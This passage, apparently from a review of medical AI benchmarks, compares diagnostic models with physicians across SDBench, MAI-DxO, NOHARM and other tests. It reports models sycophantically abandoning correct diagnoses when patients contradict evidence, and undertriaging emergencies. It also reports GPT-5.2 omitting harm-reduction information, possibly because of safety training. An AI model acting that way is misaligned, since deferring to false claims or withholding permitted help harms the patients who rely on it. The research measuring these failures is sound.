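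Training on similar cases can also raise a score, even if the model has never seen the test. When Wu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on their training cases, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 16.1% to 27.8% on their own test, MedCaseReasoning, and from 7.0% to 16.9% on the journal's conferences. Most of the gain carried over to the conferences, which come from a different source, and this suggests that the model had learned something useful. A second model, MedReason-8B, gained 5.5 points on MedCaseReasoning but only one point on the conferences. The training cases are now public, so a later model's high score on MedCaseReasoning may partly reflect training on similar cases.

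Answer options also usually raise scores by about 20 points, so GPT-6 Sol's 17.6% error rate on DiagnosisArena would probably be much higher without them.

The case text can also help the model, because a clinician has already chosen what to include. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that even the early emergency-room notes used to test o1 were written by physicians, not taken directly from patients. Text written by clinicians can also contain the answer. Buckley and colleagues gave a version of CaBot based on GPT-5.4 the referral letters of 72 patients with undiagnosed diseases, and it named the specific disease or gene for 63.9% of them. It did so for only 30.8% of the 26 patients whose letters did not mention the diagnosis. The doctors who wrote many of the other letters had probably already suspected the right disease.

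Normal findings are a weaker clue. A note that a patient has no swollen lymph nodes shows that somebody thought they were worth checking for. When Buckley and colleagues removed such findings, top-1 accuracy fell by only two or three percentage points on average.

### What happens when researchers change the question

A model that has worked out the diagnosis should usually be able to handle small changes to the question, such as the removal of the right answer. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA, a set of exam questions that includes some where the correct choice is "None of the above". The model answered 73.9% of those 115 questions correctly, compared with 94.6% of the ordinary questions. A similar situation could arise in a clinic if a doctor asked a model to choose from a shortlist that did not include the patient's disease.

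The model did far worse on 162 unanswerable questions, 100 of them about an organ that does not exist. It chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of them. The model was not warned that some questions might be unanswerable, which may have made this rate much lower. In earlier work with the same questions, GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.7% to about 50% when the instructions included a warning.

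The order of the options can change a model's answer. *CaseScope* (2026) asks models to choose among ten diagnoses for each pathology case. Leading commercial models scored between 57.3% and 78.3% when they saw each case once. When the researchers put the options in ten different orders and required a correct answer every time, the range fell to between 31.9% and 61.7%. This standard is severe, because a model with a 95% chance of being right on each attempt would pass all ten only 60% of the time, even if the order made no difference. Still, the lower scores show that a single correct answer is often less reliable than it looks.

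False information in the case has a larger effect. Sivanathan and colleagues cite MedMisBench, a set of 10,932 questions on which mean accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when researchers added a plausible falsehood. They also cite an experiment in which models accepted invented test results, signs or diagnoses and built on them in 50% to 82% of cases.

Some of these failures are excusable, because a doctor normally assumes that a laboratory result in a patient's record is real, and a model working from text cannot repeat the test. A model is more clearly at fault when it accepts a false statement that conflicts with other evidence in the case. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested this with 40 cases in which the patient's account contradicted the findings. In one, the patient denied drinking although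 blood tests pointed strongly to alcohol damage, and GPT-5 abandoned its diagnosis. Overall, GPT-5 reversed 27% of the judgements it had got right before the contradiction was added, compared with 6% for DeepSeek.

Shen and colleagues suspect that GPT-5's training to be agreeable made it accept patients' statements too readily, but they did not test this. Some newer models may resist certain kinds of misleading text. On Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, stating a harmless diagnosis in the prompt made no consistent difference.

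### Smaller models and other languages

Hospitals may prefer a small model that runs on their own computers, because it is cheaper and patient records stay on site. Such models look like a reasonable choice based on their exam scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models on exam questions, and all scored above the 60% pass mark. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, beat two much larger general models.

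This success does not always extend to other tasks. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes several small models whose medical training improved their exam scores. On tasks based on clinical records, they did worse than the general models they were built from.

Shen and colleagues found a similar problem with medical training. They compared an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with a medically trained version of the same model. When a patient's account contradicted the evidence, the original reversed 27% of its correct judgements, the same share as GPT-5, while the medically trained version reversed 50%.

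Their evidence on compression is less convincing. They tested a Qwen model whose developers had reduced its numerical precision to save memory. It judged urgency correctly in 39 of 40 clean cases, matching the best of the large models. The researchers then added irrelevant details to another set of cases and scored each model on how many relevant facts it extracted and how much irrelevant detail it included. GPT-5 scored 4.98 on this index and the compressed model only 1.06.

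Shen and colleagues conclude that the compressed model's ability collapsed under stress in a way that ordinary accuracy scores could not reveal. But it scored only 2.67 on the same index with clean text, about half of GPT-5's score, so much of the gap existed before the stress was applied. It also reversed only 5% of its correct judgements when patients contradicted the evidence, far fewer than GPT-5. The researchers attribute this stability to the model taking in too little information to be affected, which is possible but hard to reconcile with its accurate judgements of urgency. Their uncompressed comparison was a larger Qwen model, so the difference may come from size as well as compression.

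Changing the language had a larger effect. In July 2026, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (*Safety That Does Not Transfer*) tested five small models that can run offline and one leading model from Google. They wrote twelve questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. The questions concerned treatment and urgency, not diagnosis. In one, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop a six-month treatment.

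Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer down to −1 for a harmful one. The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the leading model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. Some small models failed to respond, and one answered several questions in Swahili. Others gave fluent but wrong advice, which is more dangerous because a patient might follow it.

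The raters had no clinical qualifications and often disagreed about which answers were harmful. The share of the small models' Hausa answers judged harmful fell from 38% in the first count to 25% after the researchers settled the disagreements. Even so, both raters found a wide gap between the small models and the leading one.

The result for the leading model is much less certain because the researchers lost many of its answers to technical errors. The five small models appear to account for 120 of the 128 scored answers, which would leave only eight from the leading model, four in each language. The study is therefore good evidence that these small models were unsafe in Hausa, but only weak evidence that a leading model would be safe.

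## Models and physicians compared on the same cases

A model's error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the doctors who would otherwise make the diagnosis are wrong. Suppose a model misses the disease in one patient out of five. Patients might be better off with the model if the doctors it would advise miss the disease in one out of three, but relying on it would add errors if those doctors miss it in only one out of twenty.

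### How often doctors misdiagnose in practice

In their 2015 report, the National Academies estimated that at least 5% of US adults who seek outpatient care experience a diagnostic error each year, and cited autopsy research suggesting that such errors contribute to about one death in ten. The best-known estimate for emergency departments, from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, is 7.4 million misdiagnoses a year, with death or permanent disability in 1 of every 350 patients (Antera News, 2025).

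Americans make roughly 130 million emergency visits a year, so the estimate implies an error in about 6% of them. About one misdiagnosis in twenty, or 370,000 a year, would lead to death or permanent disability. These numbers are rough because the agency took its overall rates from three studies in Canada, Spain and Switzerland with fewer than 2,000 patients between them, and because undiscovered errors cannot be counted.

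The gap between that 6% and o3's error rate of about 50% on DiagnosisArena doesn't measure how much safer doctors are, because many people who go to an emergency department have a problem that is easy to name, such as a broken wrist, and DiagnosisArena leaves such cases out. Physicians also do far worse on tests than in practice. In a Microsoft simulation built from emergency cases, they named the right disease only 47% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). A useful comparison therefore requires physicians and models to work on the same cases with the same information.

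### A test that reveals findings only on request

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced SDBench, the first version of Microsoft's simulation. In this sequential test, the model or physician must ask for each finding before diagnosing. SDBench uses 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025, from the same series of hospital conferences that CPC-Bench uses.

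Each case begins with a two- or three-sentence description of the patient. One describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. Antibiotics have not helped. At each turn, the diagnostician can ask about the patient's history or examination, order tests by name, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

A language model called the gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini) answers the questions. It has the full published case, including the diagnosis, and follows disclosure rules that physicians devised. It refuses a request for "blood work" as too vague, but gives the results if someone orders a complete blood count. It does not interpret results, and it withholds any finding that would settle the diagnosis until someone orders the exact test that shows it.

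Published cases do not contain every result a doctor might want. In early trials the gatekeeper replied that such results were not available, from which the diagnostician could infer that the real doctors had taken a different approach. The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent results that fit the rest of the case, without marking them as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, real and invented, and flagged eight, but after discussion decided that none had revealed the diagnosis. The invented results may still be tidier than real ones, since real scans often show harmless abnormalities that mislead doctors.

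A grader model, o3, then scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. A 4 means the core disease is right and any missing detail would leave treatment largely unchanged. A 3 means the general category is right but the error would change the tests or the outlook. This standard is more forgiving than DiagnosisArena's exact-match rule. For the woman with giant cell arteritis, "large-vessel vasculitis" might earn a 4 because she would get the same steroids. A strict grader could give it a 3 for naming only the category.

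o3 graded the answers and was also the model behind the best system in the test, so it might have favoured that system. Microsoft's own physicians checked this by regrading 112 diagnoses, half from the system and half from people. Only five of their verdicts on whether a diagnosis was correct differed from o3's, and in four of those they thought o3 had been too strict.

The test also records what each diagnosis would have cost. A round of questions counts as a visit and costs $300, and each medical test has a price from a large US health system's 2023 list. This discourages a model from ordering every available scan. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the total leaves out other burdens, such as the pain and risk of a biopsy or a week of waiting for a result.

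o3 scored 78.6% on SDBench, but Wu and colleagues found that it named the right disease in only 43.0% of written conference cases from the same journal, even though having to ask for everything should make SDBench harder. SDBench's more forgiving grading probably explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that a diagnostician in SDBench can order the biopsy or genetic test that settles the diagnosis, whereas a written conference case usually stops before that result. An SDBench score therefore depends partly on thinking of the decisive test, which is a real clinical skill but a different one from working out the disease without the result.

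### One model in five roles

The same researchers built a system to take the test, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. It is a procedure wrapped around an existing language model, which plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diseases, with a probability for each, and updates it after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate the leading candidates.
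- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could rule it out.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

Dr. Hypothesis is supposed to update the list by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old probability of each disease by how often that disease produces the new finding, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Take the 74-year-old woman again, with invented numbers and only two candidates. Before the doctor asks about chewing, tension headache stands at 90% and giant cell arteritis at 10%. Suppose 40% of patients with the arteritis have an aching jaw, against 2% of patients with tension headache:

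giant cell arteritis: 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.040

tension headache: 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018

After rescaling, the probability of arteritis is 69%, and a single question has reversed the order of the list. In MAI-DxO, the language model supplies these numbers itself, so they may be poor estimates even when the arithmetic is right.

After debating, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives a diagnosis. In a budgeted version of MAI-DxO, the panel sees the estimated price of each order and can cancel the order. In the most expensive version, several panels work on the case separately and another panel chooses among their diagnoses.

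Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In MAI-DxO's first round, Dr. Hypothesis noted that the timing suggested a poison from inside the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the simulated patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it, at a total cost of $795. The researchers picked this case to illustrate how the panel can help, so it doesn't show how often the panel does.

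### The scores in 2025 and 2026

For the 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians attempted the 56 newest cases through a chat window, without search engines or other outside help. They averaged 19.9% accuracy, and the best reached 41%.

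o3 alone was right in 78.6% of cases. MAI-DxO running on o3 reached 81.9% with one panel and 85.5% with several. The budgeted version scored about 80% and cost $2,396 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians and $7,850 for o3 alone. The models' main scores cover all 304 cases, while the physicians saw only 56. But the models tended to do better on those 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain their higher accuracy.

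On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a newer version of the study, with GPT-5 as the main underlying model. Antipov (2026), in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, gives the figures. On the 304 journal cases, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time. Physicians scored 22.3% without reference material and 36.1% when they could use reference works and the internet. On a new set of 325 patients who came in through emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%.

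An obvious complaint about the preprint was that physicians could not look things up. When they were allowed to, their accuracy rose by 14 points, which closed a little under a quarter of the gap. The emergency cases were more typical than the journal's puzzles, and the gap on them was 34 points, compared with 47 on the puzzles.

The claim that MAI-DxO saves money is weaker than it was in 2025. Without a spending limit, the newer system ordered about $5,431 worth of tests per case, compared with $4,725 for the physicians. Stricter limits reduced this to $2,241 with an accuracy of 80.9%, and to $1,303 with 79.6%. Cutting spending by three quarters therefore lowered accuracy by less than four points, so many of the tests seem to have added little, at least in a simulation.

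### How much the underlying model contributed

GPT-5 accounts for most of MAI-DxO's lead over physicians. With a short, plain prompt, GPT-5 alone diagnosed 78.9% of the journal cases correctly. That would have put it 42.8 percentage points ahead of physicians with references, about nine tenths of MAI-DxO's 47.1-point lead.

*Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports results for other models. The table compares their accuracy on the journal cases with o3's scores from the 2025 preprint.

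| Underlying model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
| o3 (2025) | 78.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% |

The procedure helped the weaker models most, which fits the idea that it supplies a methodical approach they lack. GPT-5.5 was an exception, because it is newer than GPT-5 but did worse alone and best of all with the panel. A plain prompt evidently does not always bring out what a model can do, so a model's result without the panel depends partly on the prompt.

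The panel made hardly any difference on the emergency cases. GPT-5 gained little in accuracy or cost, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. Microsoft's researchers replied that gains naturally shrink as models approach the highest possible score, and that the panel is meant to improve cost as well as accuracy. This is a good defense of the panel on the journal cases, where it cut GPT-5's spending by about $3,000 per case, from about $8,400. The defense is weaker for the emergency cases, because costs hardly changed and GPT-5.5 still got about 15% of the diagnoses wrong.

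MAI-DxO's accuracy ranged from about 69% to 87% depending on the underlying model, so its error rate ranged from about 13% to 31%. Nori and colleagues argue that hospitals would not need to keep up with each new release because MAI-DxO works with any model, but a hospital that changed the model would have to measure the error rate again, even if the product's name and interface stayed the same.

### Emergency patients at a Boston hospital

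A second study in *Science*, which Brodeur and colleagues published on 30 April 2026, used records of real emergency patients. The researchers, at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, tested OpenAI's 2024 model o1 in a series of experiments.

o1 read the complete text of 143 of the journal's conference cases and included the right disease in its differential diagnosis 78.3% of the time. Epocrates also gives a figure of 97.9%, which counts near misses. The difference is 28 patients for whom o1 listed a near miss but not the actual disease. Whether the near miss would have helped them depends on whether it led to the same tests. Clinicians judged the next test o1 proposed exactly right in 87.5% of cases and unhelpful in 1.5%.

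The emergency experiment used the records of 76 patients at three points, from triage on arrival to admission. At each point, o1 and two experienced physicians worked from the text available at that moment, and other physicians graded their lists of diagnoses without knowing who had written them. At triage, o1 gave the correct or a nearly correct diagnosis for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. o1's lists were also as good as the physicians' or better at the later points, but its lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available.

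At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly, while the two physicians diagnosed 42 and 38. In a sample this small, two equally good diagnosticians could plausibly differ by nine patients by chance, though a difference of thirteen is harder to attribute to chance. Two physicians are also too few to represent the profession, since a different pair might have scored ten points higher or lower. The result is good evidence that o1 could keep up with capable doctors on early, incomplete notes, and weaker evidence that it was better.

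These notes were less polished than a journal case. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the main conclusion was that the model handled the messy data of a real emergency department. One patient with a blood clot in the lungs improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the drug was failing, but the model correctly pointed to the patient's history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart. Rodman also said that the model would probably have done worse with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital.

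On a small set of teaching cases, o1 did not list significantly more of the must-not-miss diagnoses than physicians did. A small sample can hide a real advantage, so this does not prove that the two were equal. But the result matters more for safety than the headline scores, because a model can raise its average by doing better on diseases where a delay does little harm. A hospital that adopted o1 to catch more of the dangerous diseases would have had no good evidence that it does so.

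The gap was largest on written cases about managing a patient, where o1's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians with conventional resources and 41% for physicians with GPT-4. The 34% cannot reflect how physicians treat patients, because doctors who missed two thirds of what good care requires would often harm them. These marking schemes reward complete written answers, and a busy physician may do the right things without writing them all down.

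### Whether the physicians had a fair chance

The most serious complaint about Microsoft's comparison is that it used the wrong doctors. Its physicians were generalists, hospital doctors and emergency doctors who each worked alone, and neither version of the study included specialists or teams. In practice, a family doctor would refer a patient as puzzling as those in the journal to a specialist, and several specialists might discuss the case.

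Nori and colleagues accept the point but argue that no single doctor could master everything from tropical infections to rare tumours, while a language model has both a generalist's range and much of a specialist's depth. They ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital team, but do not settle the question.

As a rough estimate, in a team of three physicians, if each had an independent 36% chance of solving a case, at least one would solve it 74% of the time (1 − 0.64³). The real figure would be lower, because doctors tend to fail on the same cases and the team would have to recognise the right suggestion among the wrong ones. Even so, a team could plausibly close much of the gap. Specialists, who outperformed models within their own fields in an earlier comparison, would probably each solve well over 36% of cases. MAI-DxO's best score in 2025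 also came from a kind of team, because it pooled several panels, but the researchers compared it with physicians working alone.

The right comparison depends on where the system would be used. Nori and colleagues mention remote and poorly equipped clinics, where the alternative to the model may well be one generalist, so comparing the two is reasonable there. But MAI-DxO achieved its score by ordering tests, and a remote clinic may have no scanner and no laboratory for genetic tests. The researchers note that SDBench does not account for the availability of tests.

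The conditions also suited a model better than a person. The physicians in the 2025 study typed questions into an unfamiliar chat window. They were asked to complete as many cases as they could, and they averaged 36 each, at just under 12 minutes per case. The doctors who treated the patients could have thought about a case overnight, called a colleague or examined the patient again the next morning. In the study, nobody's health depended on the answers, and the physicians did not learn whether they had been right.

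The physicians spent far less on tests than o3 did when it worked alone, which might explain part of their low scores. Lower spending cannot explain all of it, because the budgeted MAI-DxO spent less than the physicians and was right four times as often. GPT-4o, a much weaker model, also spent less than the physicians and was right in 49.3% of cases, more than the best physician.

Physicians were barred from using outside help with good reason, because they could have found the published cases online. Models may have had a similar advantage if they had seen the cases in training. But most of the 56 newest cases were published after the training data of the models in the 2025 study ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the older ones, so memory probably did not raise those scores much. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, after all the cases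 had been published.

Both studies also removed the parts of the job that a text model cannot do. The physicians could not look at the patient, listen to the chest or notice that someone who claimed to feel fine was holding on to the bed. Brodeur and colleagues stress this limit. The comparison was even in one sense, because physicians and models had the same text, but only the physicians were prevented from using skills they use every day.

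Physicians had also written the text the model read, including the earliest emergency notes. Someone had already decided that a history of lupus was worth recording, and the model relied on that decision. In SDBench, the gatekeeper answers in clinical language, so a question about pain gets an organized medical description. A real patient might go off topic, forget the important symptom, or never have been asked about it, and models often fail to ask for the information they need.

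Given these objections, physicians would probably do better in a real hospital than they did in the tests, and models might do worse. But the objections are unlikely to explain the whole 47-point gap, especially since GPT-5 and the physicians with references worked on the same text. Current models are therefore probably better than a lone generalist at solving difficult cases on paper. How they compare with the relevant specialist is still unknown. All 15 researchers behind the October paper work for Microsoft and own its shares, and as of late October 2026, no independent group had repeated their results.

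Neither research team recommends replacing doctors with models. Raj Manrai, who worked on the April study, told Michigan Public that the findings do not support this, despite what some companies may say. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, who was not involved in the study, thought the technology might be "ready for prime time" but said that nobody yet knew how to introduce it in a way that improves care. Both teams want studies with real patients, and Microsoft is planning one at Beth Israel Deaconess.

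None of the journal cases in SDBench involves a patient who is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the test cannot show how often a system finds disease where there is none, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. A system that suspected giant cell arteritis in every older patient with a headache would be right about the 74-year-old woman, but it would also send many people with tension headaches for unnecessary biopsies. Physicians spend much of their day deciding that nothing serious is wrong, a habit that could only lower their scores on the journal cases.

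## Tests that withhold information or weigh errors by harm

Accuracy scores weight dangerous and harmless errors equally. Two models could each diagnose 95 of 100 headache patients correctly, while one mistakes five tension headaches for migraine and the other mistakes five haemorrhages for migraine. Both would get the same score, but the second model's errors could kill people. An answer that expresses uncertainty and refers the patient to a doctor also usually gets the same mark as a confident wrong answer.

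A high average can also hide a dangerous failure. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 690 scenarios designed to provoke errors and scored each response from 0 to 1. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had nearly the same average, at 0.979 and 0.973, but GPT-5's lowest score was 0.53 and Claude's was 0. The researchers conclude that worst cases reveal more about safety than averages do. But the lowest score is an unreliable way to rank models, because it depends on a single response that might not recur, and it is more useful as a reason to find out what went wrong.

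### Headache histories with parts missing

Sivanathan and colleagues imagine a 41-year-old woman who tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds while she was lifting a suitcase, which would suggest a subarachnoid haemorrhage, or bleeding around the brain. The chatbot doesn't ask how the headache started, and it suggests tension headache or migraine and recommends a routine appointment.

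In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) tested whether models become more cautious when they have less information, as a careful doctor does. They simulated 1,000 conversations between a doctor and a patient with headache or facial pain, spread evenly over 33 diagnoses. Each patient had a fixed set of facts that fitted the diagnosis, and a language model phrased the patient's answers in styles that ranged from terse to rambling. A complete conversation covered 40 clinical features. In other conversations the doctor asked about only some of these features, sometimes as few as eight.

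OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini read each transcript and made seven decisions, including a differential diagnosis, whether to order scans or a lumbar puncture (a test of the fluid around the spinal cord), and how soon somebody should see the patient. With complete histories, GPT-5.2 listed the right diagnosis in 97.5% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 84.9%. Both models always recognised migraine and tension headache, even from only eight features. But with eight features, they listed subarachnoid haemorrhage, meningitis and acute glaucoma in at most half of the cases where these were the right diagnosis.

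GPT-5.2 was hardly more cautious when it had less information. It listed an average of 5.28 possible diagnoses when given the complete history and 5.27 when given a fifth of it. For each scan or puncture, the models could answer that it was too early to decide. GPT-5.2 gave this answer in 5.2% of cases with complete histories and in only 13.8% with the shortest ones. For GPT-5-mini, the share rose from 3.5% to 7.2%.

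These rates look worse than they are, because a doctor who fears a haemorrhage but lacks the details may be right to order a scan immediately, and the study would count that as a decision rather than a deferral. Advising against a necessary test is harder to excuse, and when histories were incomplete, both models advised against every lumbar puncture that a patient with subarachnoid haemorrhage needed. The need for a lumbar puncture depends partly on whether 12 hours have passed since the headache began, but the models gave a confident yes or no even when the transcript left out the time of onset.

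Auger and Scott also measured undertriage, which means recommending care that is not urgent enough. Among patients with emergencies that threatened life or sight, GPT-5-mini recommended self-care or routine follow-up in up to 54.8% of cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from 40.5% to 69.0%, which suggests that the figure comes from only about 40 cases. Even the lower end would mean undertriaging four in ten of these patients. The result matters because GPT-5-mini reportedly runs some of the health tools that the public uses. GPT-5.2's odds of making an unsafe triage recommendation were about three times as high for women as for men, though the interval for that ratio is wide (1.4 to 7.1).

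Emergencies are far more common in this test than among people who ask a chatbot about a headache, so the results cannot predict how many users would come to harm. The models also worked from finished transcripts, so this study can't show whether a chatbot talking with the 41-year-old woman would ask how quickly the pain came on.

### Cancer cases in which the model has to ask

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) evaluated models with OncoRounds, a sequential test like SDBench. It has 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each with three rounds that follow the patient from the first visit to long-term treatment. In every round, the model requests one piece of information at a time, then gives a diagnosis, weighs the alternatives and recommends treatment.

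The 32 models averaged 66.6% on diagnosis, 58.8% on treatment and 43.6% on weighing alternatives, which was the weakest part for every one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 68.1%. The models asked for less and less as the cases went on:

| Round | Average number of requests | Share of available information obtained | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 7.5 | 56.8% | 58.0% |
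| First week in hospital | 4.2 | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| Long-term treatment | 1.8 | 25.7% | 51.2% |

In the last round, some models made only one or two requests and never received the genetic results that determine which treatment a patient should get.

Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate. The correlation was 0.69, so differences in information gathering could account for about half of the variation in accuracy between models (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of current models in this field is a failure to seek information, not a lack of knowledge. The correlation alone can't establish this, because a stronger model may both ask better questions and understand the answers better. If so, making a weak model order every test might not help it much.

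The researchers also argue that models stick with early mistakes. They write that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of right ones, but their counts show a smaller gap. Of the 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right in the last round, while 49% of the 307 right ones stayed right.

Many of the diagnoses were marked as having deteriorated only because the last round demanded more detail. In one case, models correctly identified a bone marrow disorder at the first visit and acute leukaemia when it progressed, but they lost marks for leaving out part of the formal classification, such as the genetic subtype or the risk group. By contrast, all 30 models that recognised Richter's transformation at the first visit still had it right at the end.

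A study by Rao and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, also showed the weakness in differential diagnosis. According to Peter Attia MD, a health website, the researchers took 21 models step by step through 29 cases from a medical reference work. Without partial credit, every model failed more than 80% of the questions about differential diagnosis but fewer than 40% of those about the final diagnosis. With partial credit, accuracy on differential diagnosis was about 75%, so the models usually produced much of the expected list. The safety risk depends on which items they left out, because omitting a haemorrhage is much more dangerous than omitting a harmless muscle strain.

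### How NOHARM prices an error

One way to deal with that problem is to weight each error by the harm it could do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) does this for recommendations about what to do next. (This team, led by David Wu, is different from the one that created MedCaseReasoning.) The researchers took 100 cases from messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked a specialist for advice, and rewrote the details to protect patients' privacy.

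To list what a doctor might do in each case, reasonably or unreasonably, the researchers had eight language models propose 17,278 actions, then merged similar ones until 4,249 remained. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9. The scale reflects both whether the expected benefit outweighs the harm and how serious the harm from a wrong choice would be. A model makes an error of omission when it leaves out an action the patient needs, and an error of commission when it recommends a harmful one. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

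Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. The test combines two measures:

recall = weight of the appropriate actions the model recommends ÷ weight of all the appropriate actions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision starts at 100% and falls when the model recommends inappropriate actions, with larger drops for more harmful ones. Suppose the 74-year-old woman with giant cell arteritis needs steroids today (weight 24), a biopsy (8) and advice about side effects (1). A model that omits only the steroids covers two of the three actions, but its recall is 9/33, or 27%. A model that omits only the advice has a recall of 32/33, or 97%. If both have perfect precision, their F1 scores are 43% and 98%.

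The weights are partly arbitrary. David Wu and colleagues chose them because they gave the most stable ranking of models, not because of any measurement showing that a severe error is three times as bad as a moderate one. A weighted average also lets many small successes offset one severe error, so the researchers separately report the share of cases in which a model made at least one severe error.

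### Severe errors in models and physicians

In the first version of the study, which Sivanathan and colleagues cite, recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and 76.6% of errors were omissions. In a later version, which tested 28 models, the maximum was 22.6%, and omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. Both maximums are for the worst models, and the best models made about a third as many severe errors.

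In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab five days after a dose. She turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable, but she recovered and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 gave a good answer, recommending that the next dose be cancelled and that she consult her oncologist and an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a dangerous one, suggesting going ahead more slowly, with medicines to dampen the reaction, and warning her that the next reaction could be worse.

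Doctors can notice a harmful recommendation more easily than an omission. If the model recommends a drug that once nearly killed the patient, the doctor can object, but nothing in an otherwise sensible plan draws attention to a missing test.

The omission rate is also easier to inflate. The grader model often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many omissions involved counselling or follow-up. Longer answers covered more actions, so the length limit affects the omission rate. The rates describe the potential harm if someone treated the model's answer as the whole plan, but many doctors would add the obvious steps themselves.

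Models omit information on different subjects. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 averaged 0 in two scenarios about emergencies that need quick treatment. In one scenario about harm reduction, which means making risky behaviour such as drug use less dangerous, it averaged 3.2 over five attempts. Four of the five other models averaged 0.2 or less there. GPT-5.2 may have left information out because of the subject, in which case safety training could have made its advice more harmful.

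Doing nothing was worse than following any model's advice. According to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026), doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of NOHARM cases, compared with 2.9% for AMBOSS's own product, the best performer in the July 2026 revision. Waiting months for a specialist is often closer to doing nothing than to following a model's advice.

David Wu and colleagues also recruited 101 generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six of the cases. Without AI, the physicians scored well below the leading models on F1. With access to GPT-5.4, the strongest model available when the study ran in April 2026, they improved but still scored below those models. The models had some advantages. Language models had drafted the list of actions, so the list may reflect the kind of plan they write. The scoring also rewarded complete written answers, as it did in the management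 cases that Brodeur and colleagues used. But the physicians and models received nearly the same instructions to be complete, and the best physicians' pooled answers matched the best single model, so physicians could meet the standard collectively.

The July revision found that several medical products beat the general models, whereas in the *Nature Medicine* comparison by Vishwanath and colleagues, general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate. Both results can be right, because a product that looks up guidelines and is instructed to give complete advice should do well on a test that penalizes omissions.

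Newer general models have not clearly overtaken the products. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) reports that Doximity's tool outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on NOHARM, but gives no scores. Phull is Doximity's chief medical officer, and both Doximity and AMBOSS profit from a good ranking, so a hospital should check both companies' claims against the researchers' public leaderboard.

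### Calibration and the choice not to answer

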